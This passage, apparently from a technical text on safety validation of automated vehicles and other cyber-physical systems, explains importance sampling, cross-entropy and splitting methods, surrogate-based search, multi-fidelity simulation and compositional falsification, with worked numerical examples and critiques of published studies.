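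The bound holds only for independent runs from the nominal distribution, with the same software throughout, so it doesn't apply to falsification. If a tree search finds no collision in 2,000 runs, we can't conclude that P is below 0.0015, because the search selects its runs instead of sampling them independently from that distribution.

### Drawing dangerous cases and reweighting them

Importance sampling replaces the nominal distribution p(x) with a sampling distribution q(x) that produces more failures, and then corrects for the change. Write F(x) for a function that is 1 if disturbance x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

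$$P=\int F(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\int F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The last integral is an average over draws from q, so the estimate from n such draws is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(x_i)\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the sampler draws a disturbance a hundred times as often as it really occurs, each failure that disturbance causes counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the sampler's distribution, q, can produce every failure that the real distribution, p, can.

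Suppose a system fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate this probability with a 10 percent relative error. An alternative is to draw from a normal distribution with mean 4 and weight each failure by the ratio of the original density to the new one, which is e^(8−4x). Four draws of 3.2, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.9 include three failures, with weights of 22.5, 4.5 and 0.9 in units of 10⁻⁵. Dividing the sum of these weights by four gives an estimate of 7.0 × 10⁻⁵, about twice the true value.

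The number of draws needed for a relative error r follows from the variance of F(x)w(x), just as it did for plain sampling:

$$n=\frac{1}{r^2}\left(\frac{E_q[F\,w^2]}{P^2}-1\right)$$

Here E_q is the average over draws from q. For this sampler, this average is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8. Since P² is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, n is about 100 × (5.5 − 1), or 450.

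| Mean of the sampler | Share of draws that fail | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 98% | 3,200 |

With a mean of 6, almost every draw fails, yet the estimate needs seven times as many draws as with a mean of 4. The failures just above 4 make up most of the true probability. This sampler rarely draws them, and it gives them large weights when it does. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that producing more failures does not by itself produce a better estimate.

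For the two cars, the most likely crash, at 7.7 m/s² and 1.13 seconds, is a good center for the sampler. About 350 runs sampled around it give as precise an estimate of crash frequency as 100,000 plain runs. The result of adaptive stress testing can therefore be the starting point for estimating how often failures occur.

### How to choose the sampling distribution

The best possible sampler draws only failures, in proportion to their nominal likelihood. Its density is p(x)/P for failures and zero elsewhere, where P is the probability of failure. Every weight therefore equals P, so a single run gives P exactly. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing P, so practical methods are designed to approximate it.

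The cross-entropy method searches a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, for the member closest to the ideal sampler, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If only the mean can change, the closest member has a mean equal to the weighted average of the failing draws. Early on there may be no failing draws, so the method temporarily treats the worst draws as failures, usually the worst 1 to 20 percent according to Corso and colleagues.

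In the example, with a share of 10 percent and a few thousand draws per round, the search takes three rounds. The sampler starts at mean 0, and the worst tenth of its draws exceed 1.28 and average about 1.75, which becomes the new mean. In the second round, the worst tenth exceed 3.0 and average 3.3 after reweighting. From a mean of 3.3, more than a tenth of draws exceed 4, so the third round uses the actual failure threshold of 4 and gives a final mean of 4.2.

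Multilevel splitting breaks the rare event into stages, each fairly common once the previous one has happened, and doesn't need a family of distributions. For example, a tenth of standard normal draws exceed 1.28, a tenth of those exceed 2.33, a tenth of those exceed 3.09, and a tenth of those exceed 3.72. About 32 percent of draws above 3.72 also exceed 4. The probability that a draw exceeds 4 is therefore 0.1⁴ × 0.317, or 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. At each stage, the algorithm keeps the runs with the lowest safety margins and copies them to restore the original number. It then varies the copies randomly, following the nominal distribution but never letting a copy's margin go back over the threshold.

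If all the runs in a stage were independent, splitting would take about 19,000 runs in this example to reach a 10 percent relative error. In practice it takes more, because copies of the same run resemble one another. Even 19,000 is far more than the 450 draws needed with a well-placed normal distribution, but splitting needs only a safety margin, and Corso and colleagues note that it copes better with many disturbances. Arief and colleagues know of no proof of efficiency for splitting that also covers the random changes to the copies.

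A learned sampler can adjust the disturbances as a scene unfolds. Write P(s) for the probability of failure from situation s, and s′ for the situation that follows disturbance x. The ideal rule is then

$$q(x\mid s)=p(x\mid s)\,\frac{P(s')}{P(s)}$$

Suppose hard braking has a 10 percent chance at some moment and would raise the probability of a crash from 0.001 to 0.005. The sampler should choose hard braking five times as often, which is half the time, and multiply the run's weight by 0.2 whenever it does. These crash probabilities are unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate one for every situation. Corso's thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021) reports that this is more efficient than ordinary importance sampling, but that the number of possible situations can limit it. Another option is to train a classifier on earlier versions of the software, which fail more often.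 This works only if the new version fails for similar reasons.

### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy method in 2016 to test how well a car handles a slower vehicle cutting in. They fitted a nominal distribution to about 174,000 such lane changes that instrumented cars recorded in Michigan. The disturbances were the other vehicle's speed, the gap and the time to collision. The system under test was a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, modeled roughly on a 2011 Volvo.

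Zhao and colleagues claimed to speed up testing 2,000 to 20,000 times, but importance sampling accounts for only part of this. For conflicts, in which the tested car comes too close to the other vehicle, the accelerated test needed 364 simulated lane changes and the plain one about 5,900. That is a factor of 16, while the claimed factor was about 2,800. The rest comes from how they counted distance. Each plain lane change counted as 7.64 miles, including the ordinary driving in between, and each accelerated one as about 70 metres. Simulating only the lane changes saves that driving, with or without importance sampling. Importance sampling helps more for crashes, which are much rarer than conflicts.

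*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) addressed a much larger problem, with six vehicles on two kilometres of highway and about 500 disturbances. Of these, 404 were weights in a neural network trained on traffic videos to drive the other cars. The sampler learned to box in the tested car and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20 percent. It produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling.

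That factor leaves out the runs needed to learn the sampler. For the simpler of two driving programs, O'Kelly and colleagues used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to learn the sampler and then 100,000 runs to make the estimate. At the rarest threshold, they got 19.8 dangerous events per million runs, with a standard error of 8.9. By the formula for plain sampling, using all 600,000 runs that way would have given a standard error of about 4.5. Learning a sampler makes more sense when the tester can reuse it, or when failures are much rarer.

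In a long scene, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every disturbance the sampler has changed, so many small changes can make the weights vary enormously. Feng, Yan and colleagues, in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), therefore let the other vehicles drive normally except at a few selected moments. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), trained a neural network to choose those moments and maneuvers. On the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost all the data came from moments with no danger. The "dense" version discarded those moments, 99.3 percent of all steps, and learned from the rest. To train the sampler for estimating frequencies, the researchers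 penalized each crash according to its weight, so that maximizing the reward minimized the variance of the estimate.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one run in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million for ordinary traffic. Estimating the crash rate in ordinary traffic to within 30 percent took about 91,000 tests with the trained traffic and 190 million with plain sampling, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Across all experiments, Feng and colleagues claimed speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also used the trained traffic on test tracks, where a real automated car reacted to virtual vehicles.

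The highway estimate matched the crash rate in 234 million plain runs. At one crash in 6.3 million, those runs contain only about 37 crashes, so the rate calculated from them is itself uncertain by about a third. This comparison would have exposed a large error in the highway estimate, but not one of 20 percent.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects a smaller set of tests from the largest study of everyday driving. The method looks for cases that represent ordinary traffic and also cover high-risk situations. A set with extra dangerous cases still needs weights before its failures can be turned into a rate. All of these rates also depend on the nominal distribution.

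### Missed failure regions

Importance sampling can also be badly wrong while appearing precise. Suppose the system from the worked example also fails when the variable falls below −3.5. This adds 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, for a total of 2.64 × 10⁻⁴. A tester who knows only about the failures above 4 draws 450 values from the normal distribution with mean 4. The result is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an estimated relative error of 10 percent, but the true value is about eight times as high.

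The formula gives the correct estimate on average, but only because the sampler can produce values below −3.5, which carry weights of several billion. Such a value comes up about once in 30 trillion draws, so no tester will ever see one. Arief and colleagues prove in general that, for a system that fails at both ends, the estimate approaches the probability of the region the sampler covers as failures become rarer, while the measured error stays small.

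The remedy is to sample from every failure region. A sampler that draws half its values around 4 and half around −3.5 needs about 680 draws for a 10 percent relative error. In general, the sampler needs a center at the most likely failure in each region, and a single region with a complicated shape may need several. One center is enough for the two cars, because a straight line between any two crashes in the plane of braking and reaction time passes only through crashes. With a black box, the tester usually doesn't know how many centers to use. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution can't cover two distant regions well, and splitting can lose a region if none of its runs survive an early stage.

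The cross-entropy estimates of O'Kelly and colleagues may be too low because the sampler missed some failures. They compared these estimates with plain ones at eight thresholds, and the cross-entropy estimate was lower at seven. The largest disagreement was 190 against 432 dangerous events per million runs, about 2.5 standard errors. Chance could also explain this pattern, especially since the thresholds overlap. Feng and colleagues saw a clearer underestimate when they trained the network on data it generated itself. The simulated traffic crashed more and more often during training, yet the estimated crash rate ended up too low. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging policy.

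Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the exact value. Their method assumes that making a disturbance more extreme never makes a failing run safe. This holds for the two cars, so one safe run at 7.5 m/s² and 1 second rules out a crash at every milder combination. The method counts every disturbance it cannot prove safe as a failure and estimates the probability of that larger set. The bound may be much too high, but missed failure regions cannot make it too low. The assumption often fails in traffic, where a car that cuts in earlier or brakes harder may give the tested car more time to react.

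### Checking an estimate

The effective sample size shows how much information the weighted failures contain. Over the failing runs, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

This equals the number of failures if all weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. For 450 draws from the sampler with mean 4, it is about 82, which is good. But it would still be about 82 if the system also failed below −3.5, because none of the draws land there. A low value is a reason to distrust an estimate, but a high value doesn't rule out failures the sampler never produced.

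The largest weight's share of the total shows weight concentration more clearly. With the sampler at mean 4, a single draw can supply about 2 percent of the expected total from 450 draws. At mean 6 it can supply 17 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on a few draws. This check also can't reveal a region the sampler has missed, because the very large weight that would expose it appears only if a draw lands there.

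Repeating the whole procedure from different starting points can find missed regions. A cross-entropy search that starts well above zero ends near 4 and gives an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. One that starts well below zero ends near −3.5 and gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. These estimates disagree, so at least one search missed a region. Agreement would be weaker evidence that nothing was missed, because every search may miss the same region. For example, if the safety margin stays the same until the crash, no starting point helps.

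The only check here that doesn't depend on a search is to set aside some plain runs, sampled from the nominal distribution. If n of them produce no failure outside the known regions, the total probability of the missed failures is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that bound to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 95,000 plain runs, which is many more than 450 but far fewer than 3.2 million. In the example, those runs would produce about 22 failures below −3.5 and reveal the mistake.

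## Searching when each simulation is expensive

Making 95,000 plain runs is impractical if each one takes two hours. Even testing every combination of three disturbances at 20 values each takes 20³ = 8,000 runs, or 16,000 hours, which is about 22 months on one machine. Runs with language-model agents can take similarly long, because every decision needs a call to a model. One machine can complete only about 360 two-hour runs in a month, so a team with those limits has to choose its runs carefully.

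### Gaussian-process surrogates

A surrogate model is a fast statistical approximation of a slow simulator. Engineers fit it to the runs they have already made, and it predicts the safety margin for any other disturbance in a fraction of a second. Bayesian optimization uses these predictions to choose the next disturbance to simulate, runs the real simulator on it, refits the surrogate and repeats. *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (2026) describes Gaussian processes as the default surrogate for Bayesian optimization.

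A Gaussian process treats the margins at different disturbances as jointly normal, with a higher correlation between disturbances that are closer together. A common formula for the correlation at distance r is

$$\rho = e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$$

The length scale ℓ sets how far a disturbance can move before the margin becomes hard to predict. Suppose an engineer initially expects margins to average 5 metres with a standard deviation of 4, and a first run gives 1 metre. For a disturbance with correlation ρ to that run, the predicted mean and standard deviation are

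$$\mu = 5+\rho\,(1-5),\qquad \sigma = 4\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

For a close neighbor with ρ = 0.9, the prediction is 1.4 metres with a standard deviation of 1.7. For a distant point with ρ = 0.1 it is 4.6 metres with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the run has taught us almost nothing about it. With many runs, the same calculation uses matrices:

$$\mu(x)=m+k^\top K^{-1}(y-m),\qquad \sigma^2(x)=s^2-k^\top K^{-1}k$$

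Here m and s are the initial mean and standard deviation, y lists the observed margins, K holds the covariances between the finished runs, and k holds the covariances between those runs and x. Software usually picks the length scale that makes the observed margins most probable. Once the length scale is fixed, σ depends on where the runs were and not on their results. A searcher with several machines can therefore choose a batch of runs before any of them finishes, updating σ after each choice.

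### Choosing the next run

An acquisition rule uses these predictions to choose which disturbance to simulate next. One rule ranks disturbances by their chance of failure, which is the probability that a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ falls below zero. Another, the straddle rule, ranks them by 1.96σ − |μ|, which is high where the surrogate's predictions leave it unclear whether a run would fail.

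| Candidate | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Chance of failure | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 11% | 0.28 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16% | 1.92 |
| C | −3.0 | 1.0 | 99.9% | −1.04 |

B is more likely to fail than A, even though its predicted margin is four times as high, because that prediction is so uncertain. The choice between B and C depends on the aim. C is almost certain to fail, so a searcher who needs only one failure should run it immediately. But the run would add little information about the boundary between safe and failing disturbances, which makes C the worst choice for mapping it.

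Estimating the failure probability also requires the nominal distribution. If B is a thousand times less likely than A in ordinary operation, finding out whether B fails hardly changes the estimate, so A should be simulated first. *ProEval* (2026), a method for testing generative AI, likewise uses one rule to estimate average performance and another to find failures.

### Finding one failure

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) tested a motion planner on a two-lane highway in the vehicle simulator CarMaker. The disturbances were the speeds of the tested car and the car ahead, and the distance between them. A grid of 1,331 runs contained two kinds of failure: the car left the road, or the planner found no valid path at the start.

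The search used Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the Gaussian process and runs the simulation at the point where that function predicts the worst result. On average, it found the first failure of each kind in fewer than 100 runs. A greedier rule, which favors points likely to beat the worst result so far, did not find both kinds in 5 of 10 repeats with one safety measure and in 2 of 10 with another.

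Awasthi and colleagues present this as a large saving over the grid, but they did not compare it with random search. Each of the two kinds of failure fills about 4 percent of the grid, so random search would find a given kind after about 25 runs and both after about 37. The surrogate may therefore have saved no runs compared with random search.

With three more disturbances, one search took 472 runs to find a planner failure, whereas random draws would find one after about 28. The safety measure was probably the cause. The search looked for large sideways movements, but when the planner failed at the start, the car never moved. The simulator recorded the car's starting position, which made the run look safe. The search became more reliable when it alternated between this measure and a record of whether the planner had failed.

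Random search was one of the eight entries in the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for falsification tools, according to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

### Mapping the failure boundary

A designer who wants to set operating limits needs to know where failures begin. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) compared random sampling with several rules for locating that boundary. Its first tests replaced the simulator with two-dimensional formulas whose boundaries were known, using 100 to 150 evaluations per search and 200 repeats. The surrogate was a support vector machine, a classifier that learns only which side of the boundary each run falls on.

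All the adaptive rules classified points well when the boundary curved gently. On a wavier boundary, always choosing the point closest to the estimated boundary left a larger maximum gap between the true and estimated boundaries than random sampling did, because the rule kept refining the sections it had found and missed others. The best rule spread its runs along the whole estimated boundary. For the waviest boundary, random sampling worked best at first, so an engineer who expects a complicated boundary should begin with more random runs.

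### Estimating the failure probability

Bayesian safety validation, which Robert Moss and colleagues proposed in 2023, fits a Gaussian process to records of whether the system failed in each simulation. Each round runs three new simulations: one where the Gaussian process is uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between failure and success, and one drawn from the predicted failures according to their nominal likelihood. The method initially weights the first two choices toward likely disturbances, then spreads them more widely in later rounds.

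*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* applies its method to a neural network that finds runways in camera images, using the flight simulator X-Plane. The disturbances were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 failed, and the method estimated a failure probability of 0.58 percent. At that probability, plain sampling would produce about six failures in 999 runs, and would need about 17,000 runs to estimate the probability with a relative error of 10 percent.

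Nobody knows the true failure probability of the runway detector, so the comparison with random search comes from three artificial problems with known answers. The estimates from 999 uniformly random runs and the same kind of surrogate were wrong by 26, 17 and 5 percent, compared with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 percent with the three rules. In a smaller test with two separate failure regions and 90 runs, the error was 94 percent with the boundary rule alone, 4.4 percent with the uncertainty rule alone and 3.6 percent with all three, so most of the accuracy in that test came from exploration.

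The runway estimate comes from the surrogate's predictions on a grid of 250,000 points. If the surrogate is wrong about a region, adding grid points won't correct the estimate. It is safer to use the surrogate only to decide where to sample, and then reweight the results of real runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a Gaussian process outlines the failing region before importance sampling begins.

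Complicated acquisition rules also take time to compute. In *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025), choosing 200 runs took about half an hour with conventional rules and three hours with the slowest rule. That is about 9 and 54 seconds per run, which is negligible if each simulation takes two hours but not if it takes one minute.

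### Combining cheap and costly simulators

Many teams also have a cheaper, coarser simulator. It might give the car the exact position of everything around it, while the costly one simulates lidar and tires. One way to combine them is to model the costly margin as a multiple of the cheap margin plus a correction:

$$m_{\text{costly}}(x)=c\,m_{\text{cheap}}(x)+\delta(x)$$

Suppose the fast simulator of the two braking cars omits a 0.2-second delay before the follower's brakes act. The correction is −4 metres everywhere, and a few runs of the slow simulator are enough to learn it. If the slow simulator also includes a camera that fails in low sun, the correction changes abruptly when the camera fails, and runs of the fast simulator provide little information about those cases.

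Earlier methods passed information between simulators in other ways. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) used failures from the fast simulator as demonstrations for a search in the slow one. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) also passed information from the slow simulator back to the fast one.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the two simulators would give a scene the same pass or fail result. An evolutionary search then ran the scene in the faster simulator if the classifier predicted agreement with high confidence, and in the slower one otherwise. They tested two driving programs in three kinds of scene and gave every method the same time budget, which ranged from 2.5 to 6 hours. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the slower simulator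 confirmed.

| Scene | Cheap only | Costly only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion also ran the expensive simulator 31 percent fewer times than the search that used only that simulator. The failure counts in the surrogate column can mislead. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped the pedestrian failures by type, the surrogate method had found only 11 percent of the groups, compared with 60 percent for the expensive simulator alone and 94 percent for SimFusion.

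The classifier explains only part of the gains that Sorokin and colleagues credit to it. SimFusion found just 17 to 22 percent more failures than a version that picked the simulator at random, so random switching must also have beaten the expensive simulator alone. The comparison did not include a random search over scenes.

The time saved also depends on how many searches reuse the training data. Collecting that data took 7.4 hours for one of the driving programs. Dividing this time among six searches raises the time per failure found in the pedestrian scene from 44 to 62 seconds. A team that runs only one search would need about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds needed with the slower simulator alone.

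A safe result in a simulator that takes little compute is weak evidence of safety. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenes that had passed in such a simulator and reran them in one that takes more compute. About 20 percent of the pedestrian scenes and 16 percent of the highway scenes failed.

### Many disturbances and neural surrogates

Gaussian processes become hard to use with large datasets. With 100,000 runs, the matrix K has ten billion entries and takes about 80 gigabytes. Neural networks can handle far more runs and disturbances, but an ordinary network doesn't estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. Engineers often train several networks and use their disagreement as the estimate, although networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

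Neural networks usually need thousands of examples, which is a problem if each example takes a two-hour run. One solution is to train a model to predict the system's state one step ahead. A ten-second scene with ten steps a second then supplies a hundred examples, though small prediction errors can build up from step to step. FReaK, a tool described in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), does this with a linear model instead of a neural network. If the model predicts a failure that doesn't happen in the simulator, FReaK collects more data, refits the model and tries again.

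### How surrogates fail

Before relying on a surrogate, engineers should test it on randomly drawn runs not used to fit it. If its uncertainties are right, about 95 percent of the margins in these held-out runs will lie within two standard deviations of the predictions. With 40 held-out runs, about two should fall outside that range, and ten would suggest that the surrogate's uncertainties are too small.

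A surrogate that is accurate on average can still estimate the failure probability badly. In the artificial problem where random runs led to a 26 percent error, the surrogate classified more than 99 percent of the space correctly, but its mistakes fell among the likelier failures. *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) recommends focusing on an accurate failure probability instead of accuracy everywhere, so some held-out runs should come from likely disturbances near the predicted boundary.

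Held-out runs also have to resemble the runs the search will make. SimFusion's classifier recognized 97 percent of agreements in cross-validation on the pedestrian scenes, but only 72 percent in an audit of ten scenes from the search. With so few scenes, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

**Sharp transitions.** Suppose a car stops 5 metres short of a pedestrian (a margin of 5) if its camera detects them in time, and otherwise hits them (a margin of −4). No disturbance produces a margin near zero, but a smooth Gaussian process predicts a gradual slope between the two values and may put the boundary between stopping and collision in the wrong place. Errors on the held-out runs will be large in a narrow band and small elsewhere. Betti and colleagues recommend using a classifier to find the boundary first. Engineers can then fit a separate surrogate on each side if they still need the margins.

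A surrogate works poorly with too many disturbances, because points in a space with many dimensions are far apart. If every disturbance ranges from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 0.5, two random points at a typical distance have a correlation of about 0.37 with three disturbances and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ with a hundred. With a hundred, the surrogate can't use one run to predict another, so its held-out predictions are all close to the average and have almost the same uncertainty.

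A longer length scale often helps, but the software may not find it. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains that fitting can get stuck at a short initial length scale, and describes one possible remedy, a prior that favors long ones. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) goes further and tests linear models. If the held-out predictions are still no better than the average, engineers should remove disturbances that have little effect or search for a few combinations that explain most of the variation.

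**Noisy outcomes.** If the simulator includes random sensor errors, the same disturbance can be safe in one run and cause a failure in the next. Prediction errors on held-out runs then stop shrinking as engineers add more runs. Engineers can check whether noise is the cause by repeating a few disturbances with different random seeds. If the repeats differ by about as much as the prediction errors, simulating other disturbances won't make individual outcomes predictable.

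The surrogate then needs a noise term, so that it no longer has to pass through every observed margin. The search also can't class each disturbance as simply safe or failing, because the result can vary between runs. For example, a disturbance with an average margin of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 2 metres fails in about 31 percent of runs. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (2025) instead looks for settings that avoid failure with a sufficiently high probability. If the required probability is 90 percent, this disturbance would not qualify, even if its first run was safe.

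## Searching systems built from many learned components

A Gaussian process already works poorly with a hundred disturbances, and a camera image has far more values that can be disturbed. A color picture of 1000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values, each from 0 to 255. That allows 256^1,800,000 pictures, a number with more than four million digits, and nearly all of them are static. Changing pixels and running the whole car after each change is also wasteful, because most changes don't affect the detector's output and many detector errors don't affect whether the car crashes.

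Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, proposed searching the detector and the rest of the car separately. The method has five steps:

1. Replace the detector with a perfect one, which reads true positions from the simulator, and run every condition. This needs no pictures.
2. Replace it with a detector that is always wrong, and run every condition again.
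3. Keep the conditions that are safe with the perfect detector and fail with the wrong one. These form the "region of uncertainty".
4. Run the real detector alone on pictures of those conditions and collect its errors.
5. Replay the errors in the full system. Any that cause a crash are real failures of the simulated car. If none do, revise the region and repeat.

In step 4, the search varies a few meaningful properties of a picture, such as brightness and the position of the car ahead, instead of its pixels.

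Here is a hypothetical example with 10,000 combinations of speed and distance:

| Perfect detector | Always-wrong detector | Conditions | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 7,000 | Leave out |
| Crash | Crash | 500 | Examine the brakes and controller |
| Safe | Crash | 2,500 | Search the detector for errors |

Suppose we try 20 pictures per condition and a full run takes one minute. Searching the whole system takes 200,000 runs, or 139 days. If a run without pictures takes one second, steps 1 and 2 take under six hours. Checking 50,000 pictures at 0.05 seconds each takes another 42 minutes. If the detector misses the car in 2 percent of them, replaying those 1,000 errors takes 17 hours. The total is about 23 hours. Perhaps 300 of the replays end in a crash, and the other 700 errors are harmless.

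The 7,000 conditions left out may still contain crashes, because a detector that is sometimes right can be worse than one that is always wrong. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a crossing 40 metres ahead, and a pedestrian will step into its path in 2.5 seconds. With a perfect detector, the car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 33 metres. With a detector that never detects the pedestrian, the car passes the crossing after 2 seconds, before the pedestrian gets there. But if the detector detects the pedestrian half a second late, the car reaches the crossing after 2.8 seconds at about 6 m/s and hits them.

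Dreossi and colleagues also allow a simpler version that skips step 2 and checks the detector in every condition that is safe with a perfect detector. This version would include the pedestrian case. In the example, it raises the number of conditions to check from 2,500 to 9,500 and the total time from 23 hours to almost three days.

### The emergency-braking study

The original test used a simulated car approaching a stationary one at up to 40 mph, from up to 60 metres away. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relied on AlexNet, a neural network, to detect vehicles in camera images, so the search for AlexNet's errors could skip shorter distances.

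Dreossi and colleagues tested AlexNet on 1,000 generated pictures and found that it tended to miss cars in the middle of the road in dim light. They then replayed such errors in the full system. The moving car hit a stationary car when it started 40 metres away at 25 mph, 45 metres away at 27 mph and 56 metres away at 31 mph. It stopped in time in three other cases, including one where it started 50 metres away at 28 mph. Moving the stationary car sideways allowed AlexNet to recognize it and prevented the crash at 27 mph. A different network missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this had no effect because the radar covered that distance.

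The study shows that the method can separate harmful errors from harmless ones. It does not show how much time the method saves, because Dreossi and colleagues did not search the whole system for comparison. Each replay also paired a starting speed and distance with only one picture. A real camera takes new pictures as the car approaches, so the car might miss the obstacle at 40 metres and detect it at 35.

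A second study included this feedback. A camera in a driving simulator sent images to a network trained to recognize cows, and the car braked whenever the network detected one. The network was 95 percent accurate on its validation images, yet most of the errors the search found led to a collision.

Researchers at Berkeley, where this work began, also built more general tools. Scenic is a programming language for describing a distribution of scenes, such as a car parked somewhere near the curb. VerifAI, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) introduced in *VERIFAI*, draws scenes from such a description, simulates them and uses the temporal-logic margin to choose the next ones. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) extended their use from simulation to tests of a real car. Both tools normally test the car as a whole, so they can find a crash without showing which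 component caused it.

### Tracing a crash to one component

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to Pylot, a driving program with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Two older search tools had produced 363 collisions in Pylot, and in 237 of them no single module was responsible, usually because several had made errors. Testing modules separately has a different problem, which is that a module's errors often don't make the whole system fail. When Wang and colleagues added moderate random errors to one module's output in previously safe runs, only 6 to 17 percent of the runs failed, depending on the module.

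MoDitector therefore runs the whole car but rewards scenes in which one chosen module makes large errors, the others make small ones and the car comes close to a collision. It also corrects for errors in a module's input when measuring that module's own errors. For example, if perception places a cyclist a metre too far left, MoDitector shifts the cyclist's true path by a metre before measuring the prediction's error. Across the four modules, it found about 217 collisions that it could trace to the chosen module, compared with 79 for the best competing method, although the competing methods were not designed to look for these.

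MoDitector's formula for perception error averages over detected objects, so as written it ignores a car that the detector misses completely. MoDitector also deliberately rejects collisions in which several modules go wrong together. This makes repairs easier, but it excludes most of the collisions that the older tools found.

### Contracts between components

In *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), an assume-guarantee contract for a component is a pair (A, G). The component's outputs must satisfy the guarantee G whenever its inputs satisfy the assumptions A.

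For example, a car at 20 m/s needs 33.3 metres to stop, and its controller brakes fully when the detector reports an obstacle 36 metres away. If the detector's error is guaranteed to be at most 2 metres, the obstacle is at least 34 metres away and the car stops in time. If the error can be as large as 3 metres, the obstacle may be only 33 metres away and the car can hit it, even though both components meet their specifications.

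Two contracts combine into one with these assumptions and guarantees:

$$A=(A_1\land A_2)\lor(A_1\land\lnot G_1)\lor(A_2\land\lnot G_2)$$
$$G=(G_1\lor\lnot A_1)\land(G_2\lor\lnot A_2)$$

When the detector's and controller's contracts are combined, the new guarantee is that each component keeps its own contract. The new assumption is that if both components keep their contracts, both sets of assumptions hold. The detector's guarantee can satisfy the controller's assumption, so the environment only has to satisfy the remaining assumptions, such as clear weather. Someone must still prove that the combined guarantee prevents a crash.

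Contracts for learned components usually hold only with some probability. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine test results, proofs and assumptions about such components. If one contract holds in at least a share p₁ of runs and another in at least p₂, both hold in at least

$$p_1+p_2-1$$

Two components at 99 percent therefore give at least 98 percent. This bound holds even if the components' failures are related, but it weakens quickly as components are added. With 18 components at 99 percent each, it is only 82 percent.

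Vin and colleagues tested a simulated braking system that takes the median of radar, laser and camera distances. If two of the three are accurate, the median is too. They assumed that manufacturers' guarantees covered the radar and laser in 35 percent of scenes, so they could do all their testing on the other 65 percent. After eight hours, they had shown that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59 percent of runs, whereas testing the whole system gave a lower bound of 91.55 percent. For a drone, with guarantees covering 53 percent of scenes, the lower bounds were 99.81 and 99.61 percent.

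The guarantees covered 36 percent of scenes for the car and 51 percent for the drone, and each bound on the failure rate fell by about the same percentage. The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on how much the engineer can safely assume. The braking test also contained no neural network, because its "camera" reading was the true distance plus a small random error.

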